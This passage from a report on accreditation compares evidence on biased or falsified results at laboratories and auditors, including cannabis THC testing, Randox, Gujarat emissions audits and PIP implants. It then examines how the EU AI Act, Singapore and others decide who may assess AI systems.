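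Jikomes and Zoorob (2018), in *The Cannabinoid Content of Legal Cannabis in Washington State Varies Systematically*, compared results from 2014 to 2017 at Washington's six largest cannabis laboratories. After finding duplicate entries in their data, they repeated the analysis with 215,285 results in *Author Correction* (2020). The median THC content of ordinary high-THC flower ranged from 17.6% at one laboratory to 23.1% at another. The gap remained after they accounted for the grower, the plant variety and the date, so different customers do not seem to explain it. Washington had certified these laboratories itself. Jikomes and Zoorob recommended ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation as a first step towards better results, along with a standard method and regular comparisons on disguised samples.

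Different methods could produce such gaps without any dishonesty. *The frequency distribution of reported THC concentrations of legal cannabis flower products* (Zoorob, 2021) looked for manipulation around 20% THC, the minimum many shops want in flower. Plants have no natural cutoff at 20%, so if laboratories reported what they measured, results just above it should be about as common as results just below. Results just above 20% were about 17% more common in Washington and about 43% more common in Nevada.

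The jump was only 1% at Washington's busiest laboratory, which could easily be due to chance, but 47% at two laboratories whose licences the state had suspended for irregularities. Among products from growers who had used both the busiest laboratory and the suspended ones, the jump was 2% at the busiest laboratory and 52% at the suspended ones. This points to the laboratories rather than the growers as the cause, although Zoorob calls the evidence suggestive and not proof of misconduct.

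The Nevada result is more troubling for accreditation. Since February 2018, the state's rules on *Adherence to general laboratory standards, practices, procedures and programs*, in the Nevada Administrative Code, have required laboratories to be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 by a body that has signed ILAC's recognition agreement. Zoorob's Nevada data run from December 2017 to January 2020, so the rule applied for nearly the whole period. Some results may still have come from unaccredited laboratories. Only one cannabis laboratory in the state had accreditation at the end of 2016, according to NNBW's *Sparks cannabis lab raises testing bar*, and the Nevada Cannabis Compliance Board's 2023 rules give a new laboratory a year after licensing to obtain it. The data therefore can't show that accredited laboratories were as bad as unaccredited ones, but they show that requiring accreditation did not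 remove the jump.

Oregon requires its cannabis laboratories to be accredited by a state programme whose standard builds on ISO/IEC 17025. For *Evaluating Compliance, Potency, and Pesticides in Oregon's Marijuana and Hemp Markets* (Standiford, Crowley and colleagues, 2025), the state's reference laboratory retested 50 samples of marijuana flower. The commercial laboratories had reported more THC than the reference laboratory did for 36 of the samples. Across all 50, their figures were on average 2.4 percentage points higher, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The standard error of that average is 4.1/√50, or about 0.6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

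Some of the difference may still have innocent causes, since THC levels vary from bud to bud and can fall in storage. Growers can also contribute to it by picking their strongest buds for testing or tampering with samples, which a laboratory might not notice. In 2024 the Oregon regulator accused several licence holders, including laboratories, and their employees of sampling improperly or adulterating samples.

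Hemp sellers, by contrast, want a low result, because US federal law counts cannabis flower as hemp only if it contains at most 0.3% delta-9-THC, the form of THC that the law measures. Standiford and colleagues bought 51 samples sold as hemp. The label or laboratory report showed more than 0.3% for only four of them, but the state laboratory found more than 0.3% in 38. Chemical changes in storage and tests done before harvest could again explain part of the gap. Even so, reported figures in Oregon tended to err in whichever direction was more profitable.

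Labels in Colorado were also unreliable for flower, but not for concentrates such as oils and waxes. Nearly half of the flower products in a 2025 study overstated their THC, while 96% of concentrate labels were accurate, according to Axios' *Colorado weed labels may be overselling the high, study finds* (2025). All the products had to be tested by laboratories that the state accredits. The average error was only about 2%, though University of Colorado Boulder's *Can weed labels be trusted* (2025) mentions one flower product labelled as 24% THC that contained 16%. Flower is harder to test, so part of the problem is probably technical. Errors were larger in 107 flower samples that police collected from shops in Colorado, Oregon and California. Only 32 were within 20% of the label, according to *Evaluation of dispensaries' cannabis flowers for accuracy of labeling of cannabinoids content*.

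### How honest laboratories can still produce a biased market

A client who chooses among laboratories can get inflated results even if every laboratory is honest. Standiford and colleagues point out that a laboratory may not know its results are biased even though its clients have noticed that it tends to give the answer they want. That laboratory then takes business from more accurate competitors.

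Random error is enough to produce a similar effect. Suppose a batch of flower really contains 19% THC and each laboratory measures it without bias, with a standard uncertainty of 1 percentage point. The chance that one laboratory reports 20% or more is about 16%. If the grower sends samples to four laboratories and uses only the highest result, the chance becomes:

1 − 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50, or 50%

An accreditation assessor who visited each of these laboratories would find nothing wrong, since the bias comes from the grower's choice of which result to use. Similarly, an AI developer that hired four evaluators and published only the most reassuring report would mislead its customers, even if all four had worked carefully. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they commission would address this problem, but ISO/IEC 17025 applies to laboratories and can't impose that requirement on their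 clients.

### Randox and manipulated forensic tests

Accreditation also does not reliably detect staff who deliberately falsify data. In January 2017 Randox Testing Services, which tested blood and other samples for British police forces, told the police that results at its Manchester laboratory might have been manipulated. The laboratory was accredited to ISO/IEC 17025. The suspected manipulation involved quality-control data, which an assessor would use to judge whether the tests were working.

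Nick Hurd, then the policing minister, told Parliament in November 2017 that the problem could affect more than 10,000 criminal cases. About three-quarters involved traffic offences such as drug-driving, but others involved violent crime, sexual offences and unexplained deaths. Police arranged new tests where enough of the sample remained, and courts overturned dozens of drug-driving convictions.

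Police also suspected manipulation at Trimega, an older laboratory that had tested hair and other samples, often for child protection cases. Hurd said that Trimega's record-keeping was so poor that it might never be possible to identify all the customers affected. At Randox, though, police could trace most of the cases and repeat many of the tests. The record-keeping that ISO/IEC 17025 requires may not stop a dishonest analyst, but it makes the damage much easier to repair.

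### The experiment in Gujarat

The cannabis data suggest that the client's choice of laboratory matters, but they come from markets where many other things differed too. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment on environmental auditors in the state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. Auditors needed the regulator's approval and had to meet rules on staff qualifications, so the state already had something like accreditation, though not to an ISO standard.

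The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the arrangement in several ways:

- They assigned the auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Separate technical teams visited some factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors could earn more if their readings were accurate.

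The other factories carried on as before, and their auditors reported an unusually large number of readings just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to wrongly report a factory as compliant. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

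Many auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully in the experimental group than for their ordinary clients. They evidently knew how to measure emissions properly, so more training or stricter competence checks would not have solved the problem.

The researchers introduced central payment, random assignment and repeat measurements together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from each. A government that copied only central payment might get a much smaller effect. Unlike many audits, these also produced a number, the emission reading, that a second team could check within weeks.

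### Other evidence on who chooses and pays

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits in many industries and concludes that companies should ideally neither select nor pay their own auditors. In vehicle inspection, one of its clearest examples, car owners who can choose their tester tend to pick a lenient one. Owners are also significantly less likely to return to an emissions testing station that has failed them, so strict stations lose customers.

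Hoping to sell a client other services adds to the pressure. Emissions testing stations with more to sell, such as repairs, were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. Financial auditors produced lower-quality audits when a client seemed willing to buy other services from them later. The consultancy ban in ISO/IEC 17021-1 removes the simplest version of this conflict, but a certifier can still hope to sell the same client certificates for other standards. For example, a software company might buy certification to ISO 9001, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 from one firm.

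Familiarity can have a similar effect. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient at companies they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues find mixed evidence for regular rotation of auditors as a remedy. In one study of financial audits, companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a new audit partner took over, which suggests that a fresh look helps. But a new auditor knows less about the company and may take a long time to understand its systems.

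Accreditation bodies have the same conflict of interest with the laboratories they assess. Steel and Turner suggest, but do not test, several reasons why accreditors might be too lenient: laboratories pay the accreditors' salaries and can switch to another accreditor if one is too strict, assessors and staff often know each other in a small field, and losing accreditation could put a laboratory out of business. The option to switch matters most in countries with several accreditation bodies, such as the United States.

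### Certified shortly before a disaster

Certifiers' best-known failures are individual cases, which show how an audit can go wrong but not how often it does. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for most of the 2000s, and hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. PIP could sell them across Europe because its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had checked their design documents and PIP's quality system.

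According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never examined the business records or had any implants tested. The advance notice allowed PIP to hide the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. A woman who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants.

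The court held that EU law at the time required a notified body to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records only if there were signs that a device might not meet the requirements. TÜV Rheinland could thus miss a massive fraud without necessarily breaking the rules, although the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that it had been negligent. The EU has since required notified bodies to visit makers of higher-risk medical devices unannounced at least once every five years, and normally to test a sample of the products during the visit. Audits that had relied too much on documents now include some of the work a laboratory does.

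In August 2012, the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi received a certificate for SA8000, a standard on working conditions that includes health and safety. RINA, an Italian company accredited for SA8000, issued the certificate after a local subcontractor carried out the audit. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire killed more than 250 people at the factory. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of them. In 2020 a Pakistani court found that the fire was arson. An audit could not have prevented the arson, but it should have found that workers had no way out.

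Nobody can now establish exactly what the auditors saw. The exits may have been open on the day of the audit, or the auditors may have missed or ignored the fact that they were closed. The Karachi audit was subcontracted, which should not happen with ISO/IEC 42001 because ISO/IEC 42006 bans subcontracted audits. But a company can still prepare for a visit. Raji and colleagues review a study of 205 English hospitals, where patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods.

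### Do certified companies perform better?

Comparisons of certified and uncertified companies give a more favourable picture than the disasters do. Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California and matched those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

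Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 industrial sites in the United States and found that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their pollution more than those without certification. But in a study of 37 pulp and paper mills in Quebec, Barla (2007) found that ISO 14001 certification did not reduce the amount of waste water or the amount of solid particles in it.

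All these comparisons are difficult because companies choose whether to seek a certificate. A well-run company may find it easier to get one and might have done better anyway. The researchers tried to correct for this by matching or by statistical methods, but they can only account for differences that appear in their data, and managers' attitude to safety usually does not. The studies also measure the combined effect of adopting a management system and having it audited. If certified companies improve, setting up the system may have contributed more than the audit.

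On balance, certification seems to be associated with modest average improvements in some outcomes. This is compatible with cases such as PIP, because average results are weak evidence about a company that intends to deceive its auditor. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for a comparable study, which would also need many more AI developers than exist at the frontier.

### How errors come to light

A second laboratory can often find a laboratory's error by repeating the test. The table compares the cases in which something went wrong.

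| Case | What the assessor did | What exposed the problem | Could someone repeat the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis in Oregon | Measured THC | Tests by a state laboratory | Yes, with another sample from the same batch |
| Public health laboratory in Northern Ireland | Counted bacteria | External test samples | Yes |
| Randox | Tested samples for drugs | The company's report to police, then new tests | Only if enough of the sample remained |
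| Gujarat | Measured emissions at factories | Measurements by a second team | Yes, if the team came soon afterwards |
| PIP | Audited the quality system | Ruptured implants and a government investigation | The implants could be tested, but the visits could not be repeated |
| Ali Enterprises | Audited working conditions | A fatal fire | No |

A laboratory's result can be corrected without proof of bad faith. The Oregon regulator could establish that reported THC was too high without knowing whether the cause was a dishonest analyst, a biased method or a grower's choice of buds. An auditor's conclusion is harder to challenge. If a second auditor finds locked exits a year later, the first can reply that they were open during the earlier visit. Auditors also work from samples and use judgement, so two honest auditors can reach different conclusions about the same company.

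Laboratory results and audits differ only in degree in how easily they can be checked. A laboratory's result is hard to check if the sample is gone or the method is secret. Parts of an audit can be repeated if they rest on lasting records, such as PIP's invoices. The Gujarat experiment worked because its auditors produced measurements, as laboratories do.

Laboratories' errors are therefore easier to discover than certifiers' errors, but someone still has to check for them. For years, Washington's high-reading laboratory produced results that each looked plausible alone. Outsiders discovered its bias only when they obtained the whole state's data and compared laboratories. An audit failure may stay hidden until someone is hurt, and even then the certifier can argue that it followed the rules.

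### What accreditation can correct

Accreditation works best when a laboratory's problems come from ignorance or disorganization. Assessors can tell a laboratory that its method lacks validation, that an analyst has no training record or that nobody reviews reports before release. The lower rate of outliers in the food tests, the fewer errors with the new cancer test and the early findings in Northern Ireland all fit this explanation, although none proves it.

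Accreditation does much less to limit a client's power to take its business elsewhere, despite the impartiality clauses in the standards. An assessor can check that a laboratory has a policy on commercial pressure and look for signs of such pressure in the records, but can't make a grower return to a laboratory that reported 19%.

Some governments have added their own rules. Nevada's cannabis regulator inspects laboratories itself and does not accept the accreditation body's inspection as a substitute. It also bars laboratories from compensating a client for an undesirable result. These rules make it harder for laboratories to do some favours for clients, but growers can still choose which laboratory to use.

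Accreditation bodies could also put more weight on results and less on procedures. Steel and Turner suggest comparing laboratories more often and publishing the outcomes. Disguised samples, as Jikomes and Zoorob propose, would be better still, because a laboratory that shades its results for clients could not tell which samples were tests. Evidence from financial auditing gives some support to checking completed work. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors whom the US oversight board could inspect did better audits than auditors, mostly abroad, whom it could not inspect.

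### How far these findings carry over to AI

The laboratory comparisons apply best to automated benchmark tests. Gross errors occur in these tests, such as the fault that lowered Singapore's score on a mathematics benchmark by six points in the international network's pilot. Accreditation might make such faults rarer. The cancer-test result is also encouraging for AI evaluators, because they constantly introduce new tests. But the radioactivity comparison shows that accredited laboratories can still fail to check an important assumption, and AI evaluations depend on many more untested assumptions than measurements of phosphate ore do.

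The findings on commercial pressure probably apply to AI too. Because there are few AI developers, each has more power over a commercial evaluator than any single grower has over a cannabis laboratory. A laboratory with 200 equal clients loses 0.5% of its income if one leaves, while an evaluator with five equal clients loses 20%. The pressure would be greatest on a firm that also hopes to sell the developer other services.

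However, if only two or three organisations can do a difficult assessment, a developer that dislikes one has few alternatives, and customers may notice if it switches. Non-profit evaluators that take no fees avoid the direct conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied, but they still need the developer's permission to see its models and staff. A developer can withhold that access as easily as a factory can withhold a fee. Some people have proposed paying evaluators from a central fund, which would remove the need for developers to pay them but still leave them dependent on developers for access.

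The small number of models and evaluators also rules out some of the methods that worked in other fields. Zoorob needed tens of thousands of results to detect a jump at 20%, while frontier developers together release perhaps a few dozen models a year. Assigning evaluators at random would mean little if only two were qualified, and rotating them often would waste knowledge that takes months to acquire. Repeat measurements are still possible if the developer keeps the exact version that an evaluator tested. A second team can then rerun some of the tests, as the technical teams did in Gujarat. With so few models, a regulator could have every important result checked, not just a sample.

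For certifiers of AI management systems, the closest parallels are PIP and the studies of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001. Preparing for an audit may well improve an honest developer's procedures, but a dishonest developer can show the auditors a good set of release records for the models it wants them to see. Software companies have an advantage over factories because their systems can keep a dated record of each change. If a developer preserves these logs and can't alter them, a second auditor can draw a new sample months later and check the first auditor's work. That would make an ISO/IEC 42001 audit easier to repeat than the one in Karachi, though only for facts in the logs. Auditors would still have to judge whether the company's risk criteria were reasonable.

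Governments have often done more of the auditing themselves in industries that resemble frontier AI. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States. Public bodies were more involved where failures could badly harm outsiders, risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only oversees the auditors. Frontier AI looks more like aviation on most of these criteria. The comparison shows what governments have tended to do, but Stein and colleagues did not measure which regimes worked better. A public evaluator would at least not lose income by giving a developer a bad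 result.

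## Which accreditation standard applies to bodies that assess AI under EU law?

The lead standard is ISO/IEC 17065, for product certifiers. European Accreditation (EA), the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, made this choice in *Non-aligned legislations/modules/activities* (2026), a mandatory supplement to its document EA-2/17. Bodies that assess AI under the EU's AI Act must also audit quality management systems and sometimes run tests, so they need parts of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 17025 as well. But most high-risk AI systems outside regulated products will never go to such a body, because the Act lets the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, assess the system itself.

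### Which AI systems need a notified body?

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first group is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometrics. The second is systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, if those laws require a third-party assessment of the product.

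In the Annex III group, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation, known as the digital omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. These biometric systems identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or recognise their emotions. A company that sells recruitment software checks its own compliance, even though the software may decide who gets a job interview.

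A biometrics provider can also do without a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. According to the German engineering association VDE, the provider must use a notified body if neither these standards nor the Commission's own substitute, called common specifications, are available, or if it has followed them only in part. A notified body is therefore compulsory when it has the least agreed guidance on what to check.

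AI in products follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. If that law lets a manufacturer assess its own product after applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer may still do so only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This applies to the eleven product laws that remain in one part of the Act's Annex I, which cover products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The European Union moved machinery out of that part, and the Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules.

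### How a body becomes a notified body

A certifier applies to the notifying authority in its own country. The conditions in Article 31, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 31 Requirements Relating to Notified Bodies*, include legal personality, suitable cybersecurity and independence from the provider. The article also forbids consultancy that could compromise the certifier's independence. In activeMind.legal's copy, it requires enough permanently available staff with experience of the relevant types of AI and data, which may be harder to meet than the other conditions.

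An accreditation certificate is the easiest way to prove all this, but the Act lets an applicant without one send the authority other documents instead. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object within two weeks if the applicant is accredited or within two months if it is not. A member state can have its national accreditation body assess and monitor applicants on the authority's behalf.

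The EU's medical device regulations are an exception to the usual role of accreditation, because they do not use it to demonstrate the competence of notified bodies (EA, 2026). Under the omnibus, a body can apply once for designation under both a product law and the AI Act, if the product law provides for a single application. A medical device body might therefore qualify to assess AI without being accredited.

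Each notified body may assess only the types of AI for which it has been designated. The omnibus added a list of codes for these types. A body that wants to assess software for recognising faces in video would apply for codes AIB 0201 (remote biometric identification) and AIH 0204 (AI that processes images and video). Separate codes cover generative AI and emerging technologies, including agents. EA's *Examples of scoping* (2026) advises accreditation bodies to describe scopes in the terms used by NANDO, the Commission's database of notified bodies, so that authorities can compare them easily. The document gives examples for pressure cookers, batteries and cybersecurity, but none for the AI Act.

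### Annex VII: an audit, a file review and sometimes a test

Annex VII of the Act sets out the procedure for biometric systems. Suppose a company has not fully applied harmonised standards to software it sells for identifying banned supporters in stadium camera footage. It sends a notified body a description of its quality management system and the technical documentation for each AI system covered. It must also declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, so it can't collect several assessments and use the best one, as a cannabis grower can with laboratory tests.

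The notified body examines the quality management system first. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, this system covers the design, development and testing of the AI, and the notified body monitors it after approval. The work resembles an audit under ISO/IEC 17021-1. Auditors might ask who approved the last release, or how the company handles complaints from people the software misidentified.

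The notified body then examines the technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, quotes the main rules from a late draft of the Act. Under these rules, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them. It can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can make a reasoned request for access to the model, including its parameters. External evaluators such as METR have no comparable right.

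In the stadium example, the company may have tested its software mainly on photographs of white men. The notified body would then need to run its own test on a more varied group, using a validated method and estimating the uncertainty of the results, as ISO/IEC 17025 requires. It would also have to decide what result is good enough. If the software wrongly matches one visitor in 10,000 with someone on the banned list, a crowd of 50,000 would produce about five false alarms. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify whether five false alarms would be too many.

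If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate, which for biometric systems is valid for up to four years. This last step is the part that falls under ISO/IEC 17065. If the notified body refuses, it must give detailed reasons, and if the fault lies in the training data, the company has to retrain the system before applying again. The notified body carries out periodic audits and can run more tests during them. It must also assess any change that could affect the system's compliance, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 a company can release a new model without an extra audit.

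Normally the provider chooses and pays its notified body, an arrangement that worked badly for the factories in Gujarat. The European Union changed who chooses the body for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises. These include many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI integrated into the largest online platforms. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The provider still pays that body directly, so the change is narrower than the one tested in Gujarat.

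### Why EA chose ISO/IEC 17065

EU product laws rarely name the standard to which a notified body should hold accreditation. National accreditation bodies used to choose different standards, so two notified bodies doing the same job could face different requirements. EA asked experts from its members to find the best standard for each law and procedure. It reports that its choices have been mandatory since April 2023, unless a notifying authority has published a different one.

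Most procedures in EU product law come from a common set of modules, each identified by a letter. The table shows the accreditation standard EA usually chooses for some of these modules, and also includes two procedures from the rules on construction products.

| Procedure | What the notified body does | Lead standard |
|---|---|---|
| Module A2 | Checks products at random intervals | ISO/IEC 17020 |
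| Module B | Examines a product's design or a specimen | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Module H | Assesses the manufacturer's full quality system | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Module H1 | Assesses the full quality system and the product's design | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| AI Act, Annex VII | Assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Construction products, system 3 | Determines a product's performance by testing | ISO/IEC 17025 |
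| Construction products, system 3+ | Checks an environmental sustainability assessment | ISO/IEC 17029 |

EA treats Annex VII as equivalent to module H1. The notified body has to audit the quality management system and also judge the documentation of a particular AI system, and EA considers the second task to be product certification. If the Act had required only the audit, as module H does, the lead standard would probably have been ISO/IEC 17021-1.

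Some accreditation bodies objected to how often EA chose ISO/IEC 17065. They argued that the standard did not cover testing, or that it left too little room for professional judgement. EA replied that the standard already requires certifiers to meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025 when they test, and that its general rules on competence cover judgement. This is a fair answer on paper, but in practice much depends on whether the accreditation body sends an assessor who can tell a good AI test from a bad one.

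EA's supplement also lists specific abilities that assessors must check for each procedure. For Annex VII, these are making certification decisions and assessing quality systems. The supplement does not list testing or product knowledge for Annex VII, although it requires both for type examination under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A body that expects to rely on providers' own tests might therefore gain accreditation without showing much ability to run tests itself. It would then be poorly prepared when Annex VII requires it to test.

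Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 alone is not acceptable for Annex VII, and neither is accreditation to ISO/IEC 17029 or ISO/IEC 17024. An AI testing laboratory can't become a notified body for biometrics through its laboratory accreditation alone. It could work as a subcontractor if the provider agrees and the notified body ensures that the laboratory meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies. The supplement does not list ISO/IEC 17020 or ISO/IEC 17021-1 as unacceptable, so a national authority may be free to choose one of them instead.

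### The technical report CEN/CLC/TR 17894

The standards organisations had reached the same conclusion before EA revised its document. Their report, CEN/CLC/TR 17894, identifies ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk AI. The report reviews existing practice and is not binding.

The report sorts standards into five levels. Level 1 is ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. Level 2 contains the activities they accredit, such as testing and certification. Level 3 contains the general standards for certifiers and verifiers, including ISO/IEC 17065 and ISO/IEC 17021-1. Level 4 adds field-specific rules, such as those in ISO/IEC 42006. Level 5 contains the requirements that the assessed company or product has to meet, such as those in ISO 9001. ISO/IEC 42001 would also belong there.

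A separate chapter of the report groups AI standards by the activity an assessor could use them for: management system certification, inspection, testing, validation and verification, or product certification. This grouping makes sense because a standard for measuring a classifier's accuracy is of little use for auditing a company's training records. An Annex VII assessment needs standards from several of these groups, and ISO/IEC 17065 lets the certifier combine them in one decision.

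CEN-CENELEC also gives a good argument from medical software for combining an audit with a product assessment. Nobody can test software exhaustively, so under the EU's old medical device directives, notified bodies expected software manufacturers to have their full quality system assessed as well. The current regulations no longer require this, but CEN-CENELEC knows of no software manufacturer that has chosen a route without it. The argument is at least as strong for AI, whose possible inputs are even harder to cover.

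### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has not shown that it complies with the AI Act. The certificate covers the company's management system, whereas the Act also sets requirements for each high-risk AI system, including its data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The certifier also may not be a notified body.

ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act also require different kinds of management system. The standard lets an organisation set its own objectives and risk criteria, while Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system whose purpose is compliance with the law, with procedures for monitoring a system after sale, reporting serious incidents and dealing with the authorities. A company could run an excellent ISO/IEC 42001 system aimed mainly at protecting its own business and still lack some of these procedures.

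According to CEN-CENELEC, an organisation that meets a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 does not give this presumption for Article 17 of the AI Act, so the European standards organisations began a separate standard on quality management systems, prEN 18286. The draft went out for public comment in October 2025. If the final version is cited, providers that follow it would be presumed to comply with Article 17, but they would still have to show that each AI system meets the requirements that apply to it.

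An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can still save work, because a company that already keeps risk assessments, training records and a log of corrective actions can show them to a notified body. Another draft, prEN 18285, should help notified bodies decide what evidence to ask for. VDE describes it as a framework that sets out the stages of an assessment and the types of evidence for each requirement of the Act.

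### The position in late 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The table gives the main dates, including the deadline for EA's new rules, which comes from *Notified bodies*, an announcement by the Italian accreditation body, Accredia.

| Date | What happens |
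|---|---|
| 25 June 2027 | National accreditation bodies must have procedures for EA's revised rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for Annex III systems, including biometrics |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under the Annex I product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in products |

A system already on the market before the rules take effect for its type is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A biometrics company could therefore avoid assessment by a notified body for years by continuing to sell the same version.

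Probably very few bodies, if any, can yet issue certificates under the Act. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* reported that the German company DEKRA was the first to gain accreditation for auditing high-risk biometric AI. A national authority must also notify DEKRA before it can act as a notified body. Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, warned that designation under the Act might not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the medical devices that contain AI.

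Notified bodies for products can temporarily assess AI under their existing designation if an authority has already checked their independence and competence against certain parts of Article 31. According to the omnibus's introduction, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the rules for AI in products apply in August 2028. The amended article itself gives only the January 2028 deadline for applications. It is unclear what a body may do if it applies on time but is still waiting for a decision when those rules start to apply.

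### General-purpose models

The Act does not provide for notified bodies or certificates for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and the AI Office supervises these providers directly. They can rely on a code of practice to show that they meet their duties, although the European Union states that following such a code does not give a presumption of conformity. The Act does not require external evaluators of these models to be accredited. An evaluator could still seek accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 to show that its tests are sound, but its report would not be an EU certificate. A high-risk biometric system built on one of these models may still need a notified body, like any other such system.

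## How are Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States deciding who may assess AI?

Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States have so far taken different routes from the EU, which built its rules for AI assessors around an accreditation standard, ISO/IEC 17065. Singapore accredits testing firms under its own programme. The United Kingdom is first trying to create a profession of qualified individuals, while American states and members of Congress want government agencies to designate assessors. With few exceptions, anyone in these three countries can still offer to test AI, so the governments are mostly deciding whose assessments to recognise officially.

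### Singapore's programme for testing firms

Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. The AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs it. According to Singapore's economic development agency (EDB, 2026), the foundation's reason was that businesses struggled to identify capable testers because they lacked a clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm. In *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo acknowledged that standards were at a very early stage but argued that companies need outside testers and auditors to help find their blind spots.

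The programme grew out of a "sandbox" in which the foundation pairs companies that use AI with specialist testers. Testers had examined 30 applications from 14 sectors by May, according to *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026). For example, Changi General Hospital and the firm Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis and drug doses.

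IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five accredited firms on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All except PwC appear as testers in the 13 case studies listed in the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026), so the foundation probably knew some of their work before it assessed them.

The criteria, in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, consist of a technical assessment and four checks on the company. In the technical assessment, the foundation compares each testing service that the firm claims to offer with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for applications built on large language models. It then checks that the firm:

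- has a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore
- is financially sustainable
- has the capacity to take on the work
- can actually do what its declared business scope covers

The foundation charges no fees. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply for renewal and meet any new criteria.

Accreditation shows that a firm can carry out tests within a documented scope, but the foundation warns that it does not guarantee the safety of the AI systems the firm tests. The foundation also says an assessment applies to the system at the time of the test and does not cover later updates, emergent risks, differences in how customers deploy the system, or problems that arise when it connects to other companies' software. The customer remains responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. Ng added that the foundation recognises each firm only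 for specific kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

### How the programme compares with laboratory accreditation

The programme resembles accreditation, as ISO/IEC 17000 defines the term, because the foundation assesses testers, who in turn assess AI systems. But its published criteria do not require ISO/IEC 17025. The table compares these criteria with how the Singapore Accreditation Council, the national accreditation body, accredits laboratories.

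| | AI Tester Accreditation Programme | Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI Verify Foundation | Singapore Accreditation Council |
| Scope | Specific testing services and the risks they cover | Named tests on a published schedule |
| Test methods | Compared with guidelines such as the starter kit | Verified if published, validated if the laboratory designed or changed them |
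| Measurement uncertainty | Not in the published criteria | Required |
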